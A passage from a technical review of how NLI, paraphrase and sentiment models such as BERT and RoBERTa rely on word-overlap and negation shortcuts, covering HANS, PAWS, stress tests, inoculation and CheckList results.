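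| All subsequence pairs | Not entailed | No | 5% | 9% | 25% | 23% |
| All constituent pairs | Not entailed | No | 13% | 17% | 23% | 18% |
| Passive | Entailed | Yes | 100% | 99% | 67% | 67% |
| Clause taken out of a longer sentence | Entailed | Yes | 98% | 94% | 74% | 76% |
| Phrase after the subject | Entailed | No | 100% | 98% | 85% | 86% |
| Relative clause | Entailed | No | 99% | 98% | 89% | 89% |
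| Conjunction | Entailed | No | 83% | 78% | 68% | 66% |

Accuracy on all the non-entailed overlap pairs rose from 28% to 73%. BERT improved on relative clauses and phrases after the subject, even though the added pairs contained only inversions. Min and colleagues take this as support for the missed connection hypothesis, but they think the passives may be a case of representational inadequacy, in which BERT would need many more examples.

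BERT may have learned to label a pair "non-entailment" when the hypothesis changes the order of the premise's words. This cruder explanation fits much of the table. The rule would help with all four of the constructions that improved most, but not with non-entailed passives such as "The senators were helped by the managers" paired with "The senators helped the managers", where the order stays the same. It would also make BERT label entailed passives "non-entailment", and BERT did so for 33% of them, compared with 13% of the non-entailed ones.

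But BERT can't have relied on word order alone. Among the reordered pairs, it rejected at least 81% of those that were not entailed and at most 33% of those that were. It also began to reject half of the pairs like "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary", in which the order doesn't change.

The added pairs made BERT reject more pairs in general, including entailed ones, so its accuracy on HANS as a whole rose only from 57% to 62%. A mixture of inversions and passives did slightly better. With 405 mixed pairs, BERT classified 64% of the non-entailed overlap pairs and 92% of the entailed ones correctly, and it scored 65% on HANS overall. Some of the added passives were entailments, so BERT could not fit the new pairs by rejecting every pair with high overlap.

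Other additions helped less. Passives alone raised accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs to between 31% and 43%, and they worked less well than inversions even on the passives in HANS. Shuffled sentences with random labels had no reliable effect. Inversions worked less well when Min and colleagues kept the original MNLI premise, "There are 16 El Grecos in this small collection". This premise lacks the word "contain", so the pair is not a full counterexample to the overlap shortcut.

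### The counterexamples already in MNLI

BERT's fine-tuning data, MNLI, already contains some counterexamples before any are added. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, counted 727 non-entailed pairs in MNLI whose hypothesis consists entirely of words from the premise. McCoy and colleagues had found 261, presumably because they matched words differently. Tu and colleagues suspected that these few pairs explain pre-trained models' partial success on HANS.

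Several models were fine-tuned on MNLI for 20 passes instead of the usual three or four, and the version of each with the best in-distribution accuracy was kept. Averaged over five runs, BERT scored 62.5% on HANS. The larger BERT scored 71.4%, and the two sizes of RoBERTa scored 74.1% and 77.1%. A BERT without pre-training scored 49.9%.

BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the training data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Its accuracy on held-out MNLI pairs that resemble HANS, with high overlap and no entailment, also levelled off around the tenth pass. BERT evidently learns these rare pairs more slowly than the common ones. Part of its failure on HANS therefore comes from stopping training when accuracy on MNLI levels off, as researchers normally do.

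Tu and colleagues then removed counterexamples from the training data, starting with the non-entailed MNLI pairs that had the most word overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pre-trained models were close to 50%, no better than the model without pre-training. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause a comparable drop.

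This is good evidence that the models learn from non-entailed pairs with high overlap. It does not show that the 727 pairs alone are enough, because 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, most of which have only partial overlap.

BERT scored highest on the part of HANS that matches the most common type of counterexample. About 85% of the 727 counterexamples are of the general overlap type, and few belong to the subsequence or constituent types. Counting both labels, BERT scored 75.8% on the overlap pairs but only 59.1% on the constituent pairs and 52.7% on the subsequence pairs.

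Tu and colleagues conclude that pre-training helps models generalise from a few counterexamples but does not let them extrapolate to patterns they have never seen. BERT's improvement on relative clauses after training on inversions is compatible with this conclusion. Min and colleagues added their inversions to the whole of MNLI, so BERT could also learn from the counterexamples already in it.

### PAWS, where a few hundred are not enough

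The number of counterexamples a model needs also depends on the sentences. Paraphrase identification, the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, has its own overlap shortcut. The standard training set, Quora Question Pairs (QQP), contains about 400,000 pairs of questions from Quora. Only about 1,000 pairs consist of the same words in a different order, and 80% of those are paraphrases. A model can therefore do well by treating any two questions with the same words as paraphrases.

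*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) tests this shortcut. The researchers' program labelled each word in a sentence with its part of speech or, for a name, its type (such as person or place). It then moved words and phrases between positions with the same label and used a language model to find the most natural new order. For example, it turned "Can a bad person become good?" into "Can a good person become bad?" Only about 3% of the candidates were natural enough to keep. People corrected any new sentences that needed it, then five raters judged whether each pair was a paraphrase, and the researchers kept the pairs on which at least four agreed.

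The part of PAWS made from Quora questions has 12,665 pairs, of which 31.3% are paraphrases. BERT fine-tuned on QQP scored 90.5% on QQP and 33.5% on PAWS. When Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data, BERT scored 85.0% on PAWS and still 90.5% on QQP.

A model that always answers "paraphrase" would score about 31% on PAWS, so BERT's initial 33.5% is close to what the overlap shortcut would produce. A model that always answers "not a paraphrase" would score about 69%. BERT's 85.0% with added data is about 16 points above that, which is a real improvement but a smaller one than the rise of over 50 points suggests. The Decomposable Attention model, which ignores word order, rose from 33.3% to 67.4% with the same added data. This is still below 69%, so it may have learned little more than to answer "not a paraphrase" more often.

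Better pre-training helped a lot on HANS but hardly at all on PAWS, where Tu and colleagues' models, fine-tuned on QQP, scored from 36.1% (BERT) to 42.6% (the smaller RoBERTa). By their count, QQP has 247 counterexamples, fewer than MNLI, but PAWS was also harder to learn when they fine-tuned models directly on up to about 12,000 pairs from each test. All the models quickly reached 100% on HANS, but they struggled to reach 90% on PAWS even with all the pairs. PAWS sentences are more complex and on average more than twice as long (20.7 words against 9.2), while HANS sentences come from a handful of templates.

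A final experiment by Tu and colleagues isolates the effect of a few counterexamples more cleanly than the removals from MNLI. Training BERT on QQP together with MNLI, SNLI and HANS raised its PAWS score from 36.1% to 45.9%. The score fell to 38.2% when the researchers removed 228 non-paraphrase pairs with full overlap from QQP, but only to 44.3% when they removed 228 random pairs instead. So fewer than one in a thousand QQP pairs accounted for most of the gain, and the other datasets seem to have helped mainly by making BERT better at learning from those pairs. The 45.9% score is still far below the majority baseline.

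### Extractability and evidence

In these experiments, the number of counterexamples a model needed varied with its pre-training and the construction. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed that two quantities predict which feature a fine-tuned model will use. One is how easily each feature can be extracted from the pre-trained model's internal vectors. The other is how much evidence the fine-tuning data give for using one feature over the other.

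Small classifiers called probes, trained on a model's internal vectors, can recover a great deal of grammar, yet behavioural tests show that the same models rely on shortcuts after fine-tuning. These findings are compatible if the vectors encode both the grammatical feature and the shortcut feature, but the shortcut is easier to extract.

Lovering and colleagues measure extractability by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's values to someone who has only the model's vectors. The probe learns as the transmission proceeds. It predicts each block of values after training on the earlier blocks, and a value *yᵢ* to which it gives the probability *p*(*yᵢ*) costs −log₂ *p*(*yᵢ*) bits. The total is

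*L* = −Σ log₂ *p*(*yᵢ*).

A feature that the probe learns from few examples has a small *L*. The relative extractability of the target is the ratio *L*(*s*)/*L*(*t*), where *s* is the shortcut feature and *t* is the target feature, the one that gives the right answer. If the ratio is below 1, the shortcut is easier to extract.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 sentence pairs. Feature *s* is whether every word in the hypothesis occurs in the premise, and *t* is whether the hypothesis keeps the premise's subject and object in their roles. The probe is untrained at first, so it gives each of the first 100 values of either feature a probability of 0.5, and encoding each one takes one bit.

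- For *s*, it has then learned the feature and gives each of the other 900 values a probability of 0.95. They cost 0.074 bits each, so *L*(*s*) = 100 + 67 = 167 bits.
- For *t*, it gives the next 400 values a probability of only 0.6, at 0.737 bits each, and the last 500 a probability of 0.9, at 0.152 bits each. So *L*(*t*) = 100 + 295 + 76 = 471 bits.

The ratio is 167/471, or about 0.35. The probe ends up predicting both features well, so its accuracy alone would show that the model "has" both. Description length also shows that the shortcut took far fewer examples to learn.

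The evidence comes from the training pairs on which the two features disagree. Suppose 1,000 training pairs have full overlap. If they are all entailments and the roles never change, both features fit the labels perfectly, and the model will tend to use overlap because it is easier to extract. If the hypothesis instead reverses the roles in 100 of the pairs and these are not entailed, a model that relies on overlap gets those 100 wrong, and training pushes it towards the target feature. The lower the ratio, the more such pairs the model should need. Lovering and colleagues found significant correlations between the ratio and the evidence needed, in both artificial and natural language data.

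Their account fits the experiments on HANS and PAWS. More pre-training may make grammatical roles easier to extract, so RoBERTa would need fewer counterexamples than BERT. Roles may be harder to extract from passives and from the long sentences in PAWS. This is conjecture, because neither Min and colleagues nor Tu and colleagues measured description lengths.

### Giving the rare pairs more weight

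If counterexamples are scarce, researchers can increase each one's influence on training. One common method, the product of experts, trains the main model together with a shallow model whose only inputs are shortcut features, such as the amount of overlap. The method multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the results to sum to one. After training, researchers discard the shallow model.

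Suppose there are only two labels, and for a pair with full overlap the shallow model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.9 while the main model gives it 0.5. The combined probability is then 0.9. Training changes the main model in proportion to the combined probability of the wrong label, which is 0.1 if the pair is an entailment and 0.9 if it is not. A counterexample therefore has nine times as much influence as a pair that fits the shortcut.

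*UNMASK* applies this method to shortcuts that a program finds without human labelling. GPT-4o proposed patterns in MNLI and wrote each as a line of code, and statistical tests selected ten. The researchers then edited pairs to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. For nine of the ten, this lowered the probability BERT gave to the label associated with that pattern. RoBERTa depended on six of the patterns, including all three that measure overlap. The best results on HANS came from a product of experts that also gave more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label.

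| Model and training | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent | All of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 9.5% (±9.8) | 1.4% | 5.3% | 52.4% |
| BERT, weighted product of experts | 55.5% (±18.5) | 19.3% | 34.7% | 65.0% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 80.5% (±5.5) | 30.2% | 40.7% | 74.5% |
| RoBERTa, weighted product of experts | 90.2% (±3.4) | 39.8% | 55.2% | 78.6% |

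Each average comes from three runs. BERT improved a great deal and lost little accuracy on MNLI, but its average on the overlap pairs is very uncertain. The three runs with the plain product of experts scored 37%, 51% and 75%, for an average of 54.3%. Accuracy on the subsequence pairs stayed low for both models, as one would expect if MNLI has few counterexamples of that type to reweight.

Ordinary BERT scored 52.4% here, lower than the 62.5% in the experiments by Tu and colleagues, possibly because it trained for less time. It received about 1,900 weight updates (five passes in batches of 1,024 pairs), compared with about 245,000 in their experiments (20 passes in batches of 32).

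Such methods can also overcorrect. In a comparison that Min and colleagues compiled, a 2019 product-of-experts method got 62% of the non-entailed overlap pairs right and 94% of the entailed ones. Learned-Mixin, a related method, got 77% of the non-entailed pairs right but only 68% of the entailed ones.

Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, found a more extreme case. Their ordinary BERT predicted "entailment" for 94.7% of HANS and scored 52%. When they added a graph of each sentence's meaning to the input, written out as text, BERT predicted "non-entailment" for 86.6% of HANS and its overall score fell to 47%. The results on the non-entailed pairs alone would have shown a large improvement.

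### Larger models with fewer examples

*Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) on only 1,000 MNLI pairs. Both models scored about 92% on MNLI and over 99% on the entailed HANS pairs, but LLaMA got 39.2% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right and Qwen got 45.1%.

Even by the higher count of 727 full counterexamples in the MNLI training set, a random sample of 1,000 pairs would contain only one or two. With so few, the larger models did much better than BERT usually does with all of MNLI, so they had probably learned something relevant in pre-training. They still labelled more than half of the non-entailed pairs as entailed.

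The researchers also tried to replace the missing counterexamples with a written rule. One instruction told the model to use the full meaning of both sentences, and another told it to follow the overlap shortcut. Training minimised

*L*₀ + λ(*L*₊ − γ*L*₋),

where *L*₀ is the ordinary loss, *L*₊ and *L*₋ are the losses with the good and the bad instruction in the input, and λ and γ set their weights. The minus sign rewards the model for giving the correct label a lower probability when it has the bad instruction. At test time, the model received neither instruction.

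Accuracy on the non-entailed pairs rose to 47.5% for LLaMA and 50.3% for Qwen, with almost no loss on the entailed pairs. Just putting the good instruction in front of each training pair gave 42.3% for LLaMA, a small gain, and 43.4% for Qwen, a small loss. The instructions describe all three HANS shortcuts, so this method depends on knowing in advance what will be tested, whereas *UNMASK* found its overlap patterns from MNLI alone.

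Size also doesn't make up for a lack of training data. After fine-tuning on 1,000 ordinary MNLI pairs, LLaMA and Qwen reached 92% accuracy on MNLI but scored 69.6% and 72.2% on HANS as a whole, so the pairs were too few to remove the overlap shortcut. The larger RoBERTa model has less than a twentieth of LLaMA's parameters, but it scored 77.1% in experiments by Tu and colleagues, who trained it on all of MNLI for many more passes. GPT-4o scored 82% without fine-tuning when Min, Yang and Wein prompted it. None of these models is current, and a stronger one might need no counterexamples.

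## Meaningless negations added to test sentences, and retraining on a few of them

A year before HANS, in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) tested whether models change their answers when a sentence gains a few words that don't affect its meaning. They first examined 100 errors that a leading model had made on MNLI, and attributed 29% to word overlap and 13% to words such as "no" and "not", which seemed to push the model towards "contradiction". Then they wrote programs that turn the MNLI development set into a separate stress test for each suspected cause.

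- The negation test adds "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis, as in "The country's history has been turbulent and false is not true".
- The word overlap test adds "and true is true" instead.
- The length mismatch test adds "and true is true" five times to the premise and leaves the hypothesis alone.
- The spelling test swaps two neighbouring letters in one word of the hypothesis, or replaces a letter with one next to it on the keyboard.

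The added clauses don't change the correct answer because they are true regardless of the premise. If *h* is the hypothesis and *T* is always true, then "*h* and *T*" is true in exactly the same situations as *h*.

All six models in the original study predate transformers, the network design behind BERT and nearly all later language models. In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020) ran the same tests on the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, all pre-trained transformers. The table shows these three models and three of the older ones, all BiLSTMs (networks that read a sentence word by word in both directions).

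| Model | MNLI | Negation | Word overlap | Length mismatch | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked BiLSTM | 74.2% | 39.5% | 47.2% | 48.2% | 51.1% |
| Gated BiLSTM | 73.7% | 52.4% | 58.3% | 63.7% | 68.3% |
| Simple BiLSTM | 70.2% | 51.4% | 57.0% | 49.7% | 65.0% |
| BERT | 86.0% | 57.3% | 61.2% | 83.7% | 79.5% |
| XLNet | 89.2% | 60.0% | 71.0% | 87.2% | 83.5% |
| RoBERTa | 90.0% | 59.0% | 64.3% | 87.5% | 85.3% |

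On the negation test, the transformers lost 29 to 31 points, more than the simple BiLSTM did, and the six older models lost about 23 points on average. Aspillaga and colleagues conclude that transformers are more robust. This is clearly true for length mismatch and spelling, but these results don't support it for negation.

### Ignoring a negation

A model can pass the negation test by skipping the added clause, without working out what "not" does to the rest of a sentence. Deleting only the "not" would leave "false is true", but the test doesn't measure whether a model notices this. So neither passing nor failing the test shows how well a model handles negations that decide the answer.

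It's also doubtful that the "not" causes most of the failure. The word overlap test is a useful control because it adds a similar clause without a negation. That clause lowered the nine models' scores by 10 to 27 points, and the version with "not" lowered them by only 3 to 11 points more. Even this difference may be due to length rather than negation, since "false is not true" is one word longer.

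The types of error support the same conclusion. All six models wrongly labelled pairs "neutral" more often, but Naik and colleagues found no increase in wrong "contradiction" labels, which would be expected if the models associated "not" with contradiction. They concluded that the added words had made the hypothesis less similar to the premise, and that this mattered more than the negation.

The name "word overlap test" is therefore misleading. In HANS, the overlap is complete, and a model that relies on it answers "entailment" too often. The stress test lowers the overlap, so the same model should answer "entailment" too rarely. A change that improves a model's score on one test could lower its score on the other.

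Lower overlap can't be the whole explanation either, at least for transformers. When Aspillaga and colleagues added "and true is true" to the hypothesis once, XLNet's accuracy fell by about 20 points. Adding more copies lowers the overlap further, but XLNet's accuracy rose again and was almost back to its original level with five. RoBERTa's errors don't fit the explanation because it mostly mistook neutral pairs for entailments, whereas BERT and XLNet mostly did the reverse, as the older models had. Perhaps adding an obviously true clause made the whole hypothesis seem true.

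People cope well with the added clauses. Annotators' labels matched the correct ones for 91% of the word overlap pairs and 85% of the length mismatch pairs, which is similar to agreement on MNLI. Naik and colleagues report no figure for the negation test.

### Larger models and prompted models

Larger models did better on these tests, but the problem remained. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, fine-tuned 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters. The best accuracy was 76.8% on the negation test, 83.1% on the word overlap test, and about 90% on the spelling and length mismatch tests, compared with about 91% on in-distribution examples.

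Prompted models also had trouble. Yuan and colleagues added one of six clauses, such as "and green is not red", to the hypotheses of 3,000 MNLI pairs. Without worked examples, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. Asking it to reason step by step raised accuracy only to 58.3%, but adding worked examples with written reasoning raised it to 67.3%. Unlike the older models, GPT-4 answered "contradiction" more often when a clause was added, as one would expect if the negation itself misled it.

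A flaw in the test causes some of that drop. One of the six clauses, "and history never change", is ungrammatical and not a logical truth, so a careful reader could reject an "entailed" hypothesis that contains it. If the clauses were equally common, this flaw affected about one in 18 pairs, far too few to explain a 31-point loss.

Good scores on altered MNLI pairs also need careful interpretation, because the pairs keep the clues that crowd workers left in the hypotheses. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports that models answering directly kept 36–72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI after all nouns were removed. On ANLI, which people wrote to fool models, they kept 14–29%. Such changes had less effect on pairs that a model could solve from the hypothesis alone. So a model that is hardly affected by spelling errors may understand the misspelled words, or it may be relying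 on clues that the errors leave intact.

### Inoculation and its three outcomes

People writing sentences for MNLI had no reason to add "and false is not true", so the models might have failed simply because they had never seen such a sentence. Liu, Schwartz and Smith designed inoculation, the brief retraining in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, to distinguish failures caused by unfamiliar sentences from failures caused by a weakness in the model. Inoculation has four steps.

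1. Fine-tune the model on the original dataset and measure its accuracy on the original test and on the behavioural test. The difference is the gap to explain.
2. Set aside a small sample of examples made in the same way as the behavioural test.
3. Continue fine-tuning on this sample alone, and stop when accuracy on the original development set has not improved for five passes.
4. Measure accuracy on both tests again.

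They distinguish three outcomes. If the gap closes and the original score stays high, the original training data probably lacked variety. If neither score changes, the model seems unable to learn what the test requires. If the original score falls, whatever happens to the test score, the new examples conflict with the old ones, perhaps because the labels are distributed differently or because one dataset contains clues that the other lacks.

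Liu and his co-authors applied the method to ESIM and DA, two of the older models that also failed HANS. On both the negation and word overlap tests, ESIM closed more than 90% of the gap with just 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of the MNLI training set, and its performance on MNLI changed little. DA also recovered quickly. The original failure on these two tests is therefore weak evidence of what such models can learn.

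Spelling errors and length mismatch gave the second outcome, as retraining on up to 1,000 examples helped little. A version of ESIM that also read words letter by letter did no better on spelling. The length-mismatch result means less because ESIM's gap was only 2.5 points before retraining. The transformers did not share either weakness, losing at most seven points on either test without any inoculation. The second outcome therefore shows a limit of the model tested, and better pre-training may remove that limit.

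The recovery figures are probably a little too high, because for each sample size the researchers reported the learning rate that gave the best score on the behavioural test itself.

### A numerical test that three rules can pass

The numerical reasoning test, whose pairs come from algebra problems, produced the third outcome. In one pair, Tim having 350 pounds of cement entails that he has less than 750 pounds. ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples and DA with 750, but both then did substantially worse on MNLI.

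Nobody learns arithmetic from 100 sentence pairs, so Liu and his co-authors looked for an easier way to pass. They found three rules that ignore the numbers:

| Rule, applied in this order | Pairs it covers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sentence has "more than" or "less than": contradiction | 1,235 | 1,235 |
| The hypothesis has one of these phrases: neutral | 2,664 | 2,532 |
| The premise has one of these phrases: entailment | 3,697 | 2,466 |

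Together, the rules get 6,233 of the 7,596 pairs right, or 82%. They work because of how Naik and colleagues made the test. To produce an entailed pair, their program changed a number and put "more than" or "less than" in front of it. To produce a neutral pair, it swapped the two sentences of an entailed pair, so the position of the phrase gives the label away. (By this recipe the phrase should be in the hypothesis of the entailed pairs, so the last two rules seem to have the sentences the wrong way round. The 82% is the same either way.)

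A rapid recovery can therefore mean that a test is easy to pass with a shortcut. The fall on MNLI was a warning sign here, since a rule like "answer 'neutral' if the hypothesis contains 'more than'" lowers accuracy elsewhere. But a rule that applies only to odd sentences would not lower accuracy on MNLI, and inoculation would then give the first outcome even if the model had learned nothing general.

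### What a closed gap leaves open

This may well have happened with the negation test. Naik and colleagues had already retrained two of their models on MNLI plus a copy of every training pair with "and false is not true" added. The simple BiLSTM rose from 51.4% to 68.9% on the negation test and kept its 70.2% on MNLI. When they replaced the added clause with "and green is not red", it scored 49.0%, so it had learned to disregard one particular phrase. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* did not include such a check, so the 100 examples may have taught ESIM only to disregard the phrase they contained.

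Unbalanced labels are another limitation. In one of the stress tests, a program replaces a word with its opposite, and the correct answer is always "contradiction". After inoculation, a model can get a perfect score by always giving that answer, but its MNLI score will then collapse. Liu and his co-authors left this test out because they would have learned almost nothing from the result.

The same problem may affect a later experiment with a transformer. In *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa to judge hypotheses against tables of facts from Wikipedia. They then inoculated it with 100 pairs containing edited hypotheses. Its accuracy on edited pairs with a changed label rose from 51.5% to 57.9%, but its score on the standard test fell from 74.9% to 67.4%. They took this as the third outcome and attributed it to the model's reliance on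 clues in the data.

However, they had avoided editing neutral pairs, so the inoculation examples apparently included only entailments and contradictions. Accuracy on original pairs with those two labels hardly changed (68.9% before and 68.1% after), so most of the loss on the standard test probably came from neutral pairs.

### Varying the training and test sets separately

Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, refined the method to test how far the new learning generalizes. In ordinary inoculation, the extra training examples and the test examples come from the same source. Rozen and colleagues made them differ in one respect at a time, such as sentence complexity or vocabulary, and kept them otherwise as similar as possible.

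They turned sentences from MNLI into templates and had crowd workers write phrases to fill the slots. This gave them hundreds of premises with nearly the same structure for each template. They used BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, and chose two kinds of inference: the dative alternation, by which "I baked him a cake" entails "I baked a cake for him", and reasoning with "more than" and "less than".

The dative test included contradictions made by deleting the thing given. For example, "The allies have promised to lend Italy some of their land" became "The allies have promised to lend Italy". Before any extra training, BERT got 99.9% of the entailments right but only 2.3% of the contradictions, much like its results on HANS. After extra training on 4,000 examples, its accuracy on the contradictions rose to about 90%, while its accuracy on MNLI fell by about two points. Under the usual interpretation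 of inoculation, this means that MNLI had simply lacked such sentences.

In the controlled version, BERT did well on simple sentences whether it had trained on simple or complex ones, but it did clearly worse on complex sentences if it had trained only on simple ones. Testing it on new main verbs made little difference. Teaching BERT the dative alternation therefore requires sentences of varied structure, but not a long list of verbs.

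On the numerical pairs, BERT began at 39.8%, and after about 10,000 varied examples it seemed to have learned the task, though its MNLI score fell by up to 6.5 points. A more refined test reversed that conclusion. Rozen and colleagues then trained BERT only on numbers from 30 to 49, and it did much better on new sentences with numbers in that range than on sentences with numbers from 60 to 79 or from 200 to 299. On the two higher ranges it stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples, although the sentence templates were the same. Sentence complexity mattered little for this task.

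Rozen and colleagues infer that BERT had mostly memorised which numbers are larger than which, and they call this an inherent weakness of the model. Memorisation is plausible, because the range from 30 to 49 contains only 20 numbers, which form 190 different pairs. But the experiment does not show that the weakness is inherent, because memorising those pairs fits the training data as well as knowing how numbers work. Training on a wide range and testing on numbers outside it would give stronger evidence about BERT itself.

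## CheckList tests of sentiment and paraphrase models

Most of the tests so far concern NLI, and each targets one or two suspected weaknesses. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) proposed CheckList, a general method for writing behavioural tests. They applied it to sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative), paraphrase identification and reading comprehension. Models that seemed as accurate as people on the standard datasets failed many of the tests, including simple ones containing "not".

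### Three types of test

CheckList borrows from software testing, where engineers often check a program's outputs for chosen inputs without looking at its code. CheckList users draw up a grid with a row for each capability, such as vocabulary or negation, and a column for each type of test.

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers. One negation template is "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}", which produces sentences like "I didn't love the food". The correct answer is "negative", and Google's commercial system got 76.4% of these sentences wrong.
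- An invariance test changes an input in a way that shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline.
- A directional expectation test changes an input in a way that should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet shouldn't make its sentiment more positive.

Ribeiro and colleagues give only minimum functionality tests for negation, but invariance and directional tests are also possible. In *Test It Before You Trust It*, Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025) rewrote "I'm so tired" as "I'm so not energetic", which should leave the sentiment unchanged. A directional test could change "I loved the food" to "I didn't love the food" and check that the predicted sentiment becomes less positive.

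Invariance tests and many directional tests need no labelled data, because they compare a model's answers to two versions of an input. But a model can pass every invariance test by always giving the same answer.

### Failure rates on sentiment

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment systems that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling in November 2019. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa fine-tuned on SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, on which the models scored 92.7% and 94.8%. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers. The first two tests contain no negation and serve as controls.

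| Example | Correct answer | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That cabin crew is extraordinary" | Positive (or negative, for negative words) | 4.0% | 15.0% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| "The company is Australian" | Neutral | 0.0% | 7.6% | 4.8% | 94.6% | 81.8% |
| "This aircraft is not private" | Neutral | 40.4% | 39.6% | 74.2% | 98.4% | 95.4% |
| "The food is not poor" | Positive or neutral | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
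| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | Positive or neutral | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great" | Negative | 98.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 74.0% | 30.2% |

The commercial systems failed almost completely when the negation was far from the word it applied to. BERT was trained on film reviews but made no errors on the first control, so neither the airline vocabulary nor the short sentences caused its failures.

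RoBERTa did far better than BERT on "but it wasn't", although both were fine-tuned on SST-2. So this training data was enough for at least one pre-trained model to pass the test. But the comparison used only one fine-tuned copy of each model, and BERT's scores on HANS varied a great deal between runs.

These failures barely show up in SST-2 accuracy. About 18% of the SST-2 validation sentences contain a negation. BERT labelled 91.5% of those correctly and RoBERTa 93.9%, each about one point below its overall score. In a film review, other words often indicate the opinion, so a model can misread the negation and still choose the right label.

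Microsoft's team already had a benchmark for negation, but in a five-hour session with CheckList, the team found many bugs it hadn't known about.

### A label the models did not have

SST-2 has only two labels, "positive" and "negative", but some CheckList tests require "neutral". Ribeiro and colleagues therefore counted an answer as neutral if the model gave "positive" a probability between 1/3 and 2/3. They acknowledge that BERT and RoBERTa do poorly on neutral sentences because they were trained on only two labels.

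This conversion treats uncertainty as neutrality. Fine-tuning on SST-2 rewards a model for moving its probability towards 0 or 1 on every sentence. In *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) found that a BERT model fine-tuned on SST-2 gave its chosen label an average probability of 0.97 on the CheckList sentences. An answer counts as neutral only if that probability is at most 2/3. If a share *f* of the answers are neutral, the average can be at most 1 − *f*/3, so an average of 0.97 means the model called at most 9% of the sentences neutral, whatever it had learned about negation.

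The controls help separate the two problems. The failure rate of the commercial systems, which can answer "neutral", is 32 to 69 points higher on sentences such as "This aircraft is not private" than on sentences such as "The company is Australian". The difference is 4 points for BERT and 14 for RoBERTa, because both already fail most neutral sentences without negation. The sentences in the two tests differ in other ways too, but most of BERT's 98.4% failure rate is clearly not caused by the word "not".

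Leaving out the neutral test reverses the order of BERT and Microsoft. BERT's average failure rate on all four negation tests is 68%, slightly worse than Microsoft's 64%. On the other three tests, BERT averages 57% and Microsoft 72%. RoBERTa's average falls from 34% to 13%.

Among the remaining tests, the conversion makes "positive or neutral" tests easier, because a model passes with a positive probability just over 1/3 instead of 1/2, and "negative" tests harder, because the probability must be below 1/3. These models are so confident that few of their probabilities should fall between 1/3 and 1/2, so the failures on "given it's a Tuesday" are probably genuine.

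Other evidence also suggests that the missing label isn't the whole explanation. *SYNTHEVAL* (2024) tested two sentiment models, a large RoBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT, on templates that, like the models, used only positive and negative labels. Both models scored above 90% on SST-2 but consistently failed on negation.

With a prompted model, testers can offer "neutral" as an answer. Racharak and colleagues did this for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, using 50 chat messages. Without worked examples, GPT-4o passed 88% of the negation tests and Gemini passed 78%. GPT-4o did no better when the researchers replaced words with synonyms or added typos (84% each), so its errors were not specific to negation. The scoring is somewhat unclear because Racharak and colleagues define a negation test as one that should reverse or adjust the answer, but their examples, such as replacing "tired" with "not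 energetic", preserve it.

### Paraphrase: "not" and changes of order

Ribeiro and colleagues tested paraphrase identification in BERT and RoBERTa after fine-tuning them on the Quora dataset QQP, where both had scored about 91%. The tests use the same two labels as QQP, "same meaning" and "different meaning".

| Question pair | Correct answer | Do the names or nouns change order? | BERT wrong | RoBERTa wrong |
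|---|---|---|---|---|
| "…become a person who is not biased?" / "…become a biased person?" | Different | – | 18.6% | 0.0% |
| "…become a positive person?" / "…become a person who is not negative?" | Same | – | 81.6% | 88.6% |
| "Are tigers heavier than insects?" / "What is heavier, insects or tigers?" | Same | Yes | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| "Is Nicole related to Heather?" / "Is Heather related to Nicole?" | Same | Yes | 81.8% | 100.0% |
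| "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" / "Is Ethan hurting Sean?" | Different | Yes | 71.4% | 100.0% |
| "Does Anna love Benjamin?" / "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" | Same | Yes | 65.8% | 98.6% |
| "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" / "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?" | Different | No | 97.4% | 100.0% |

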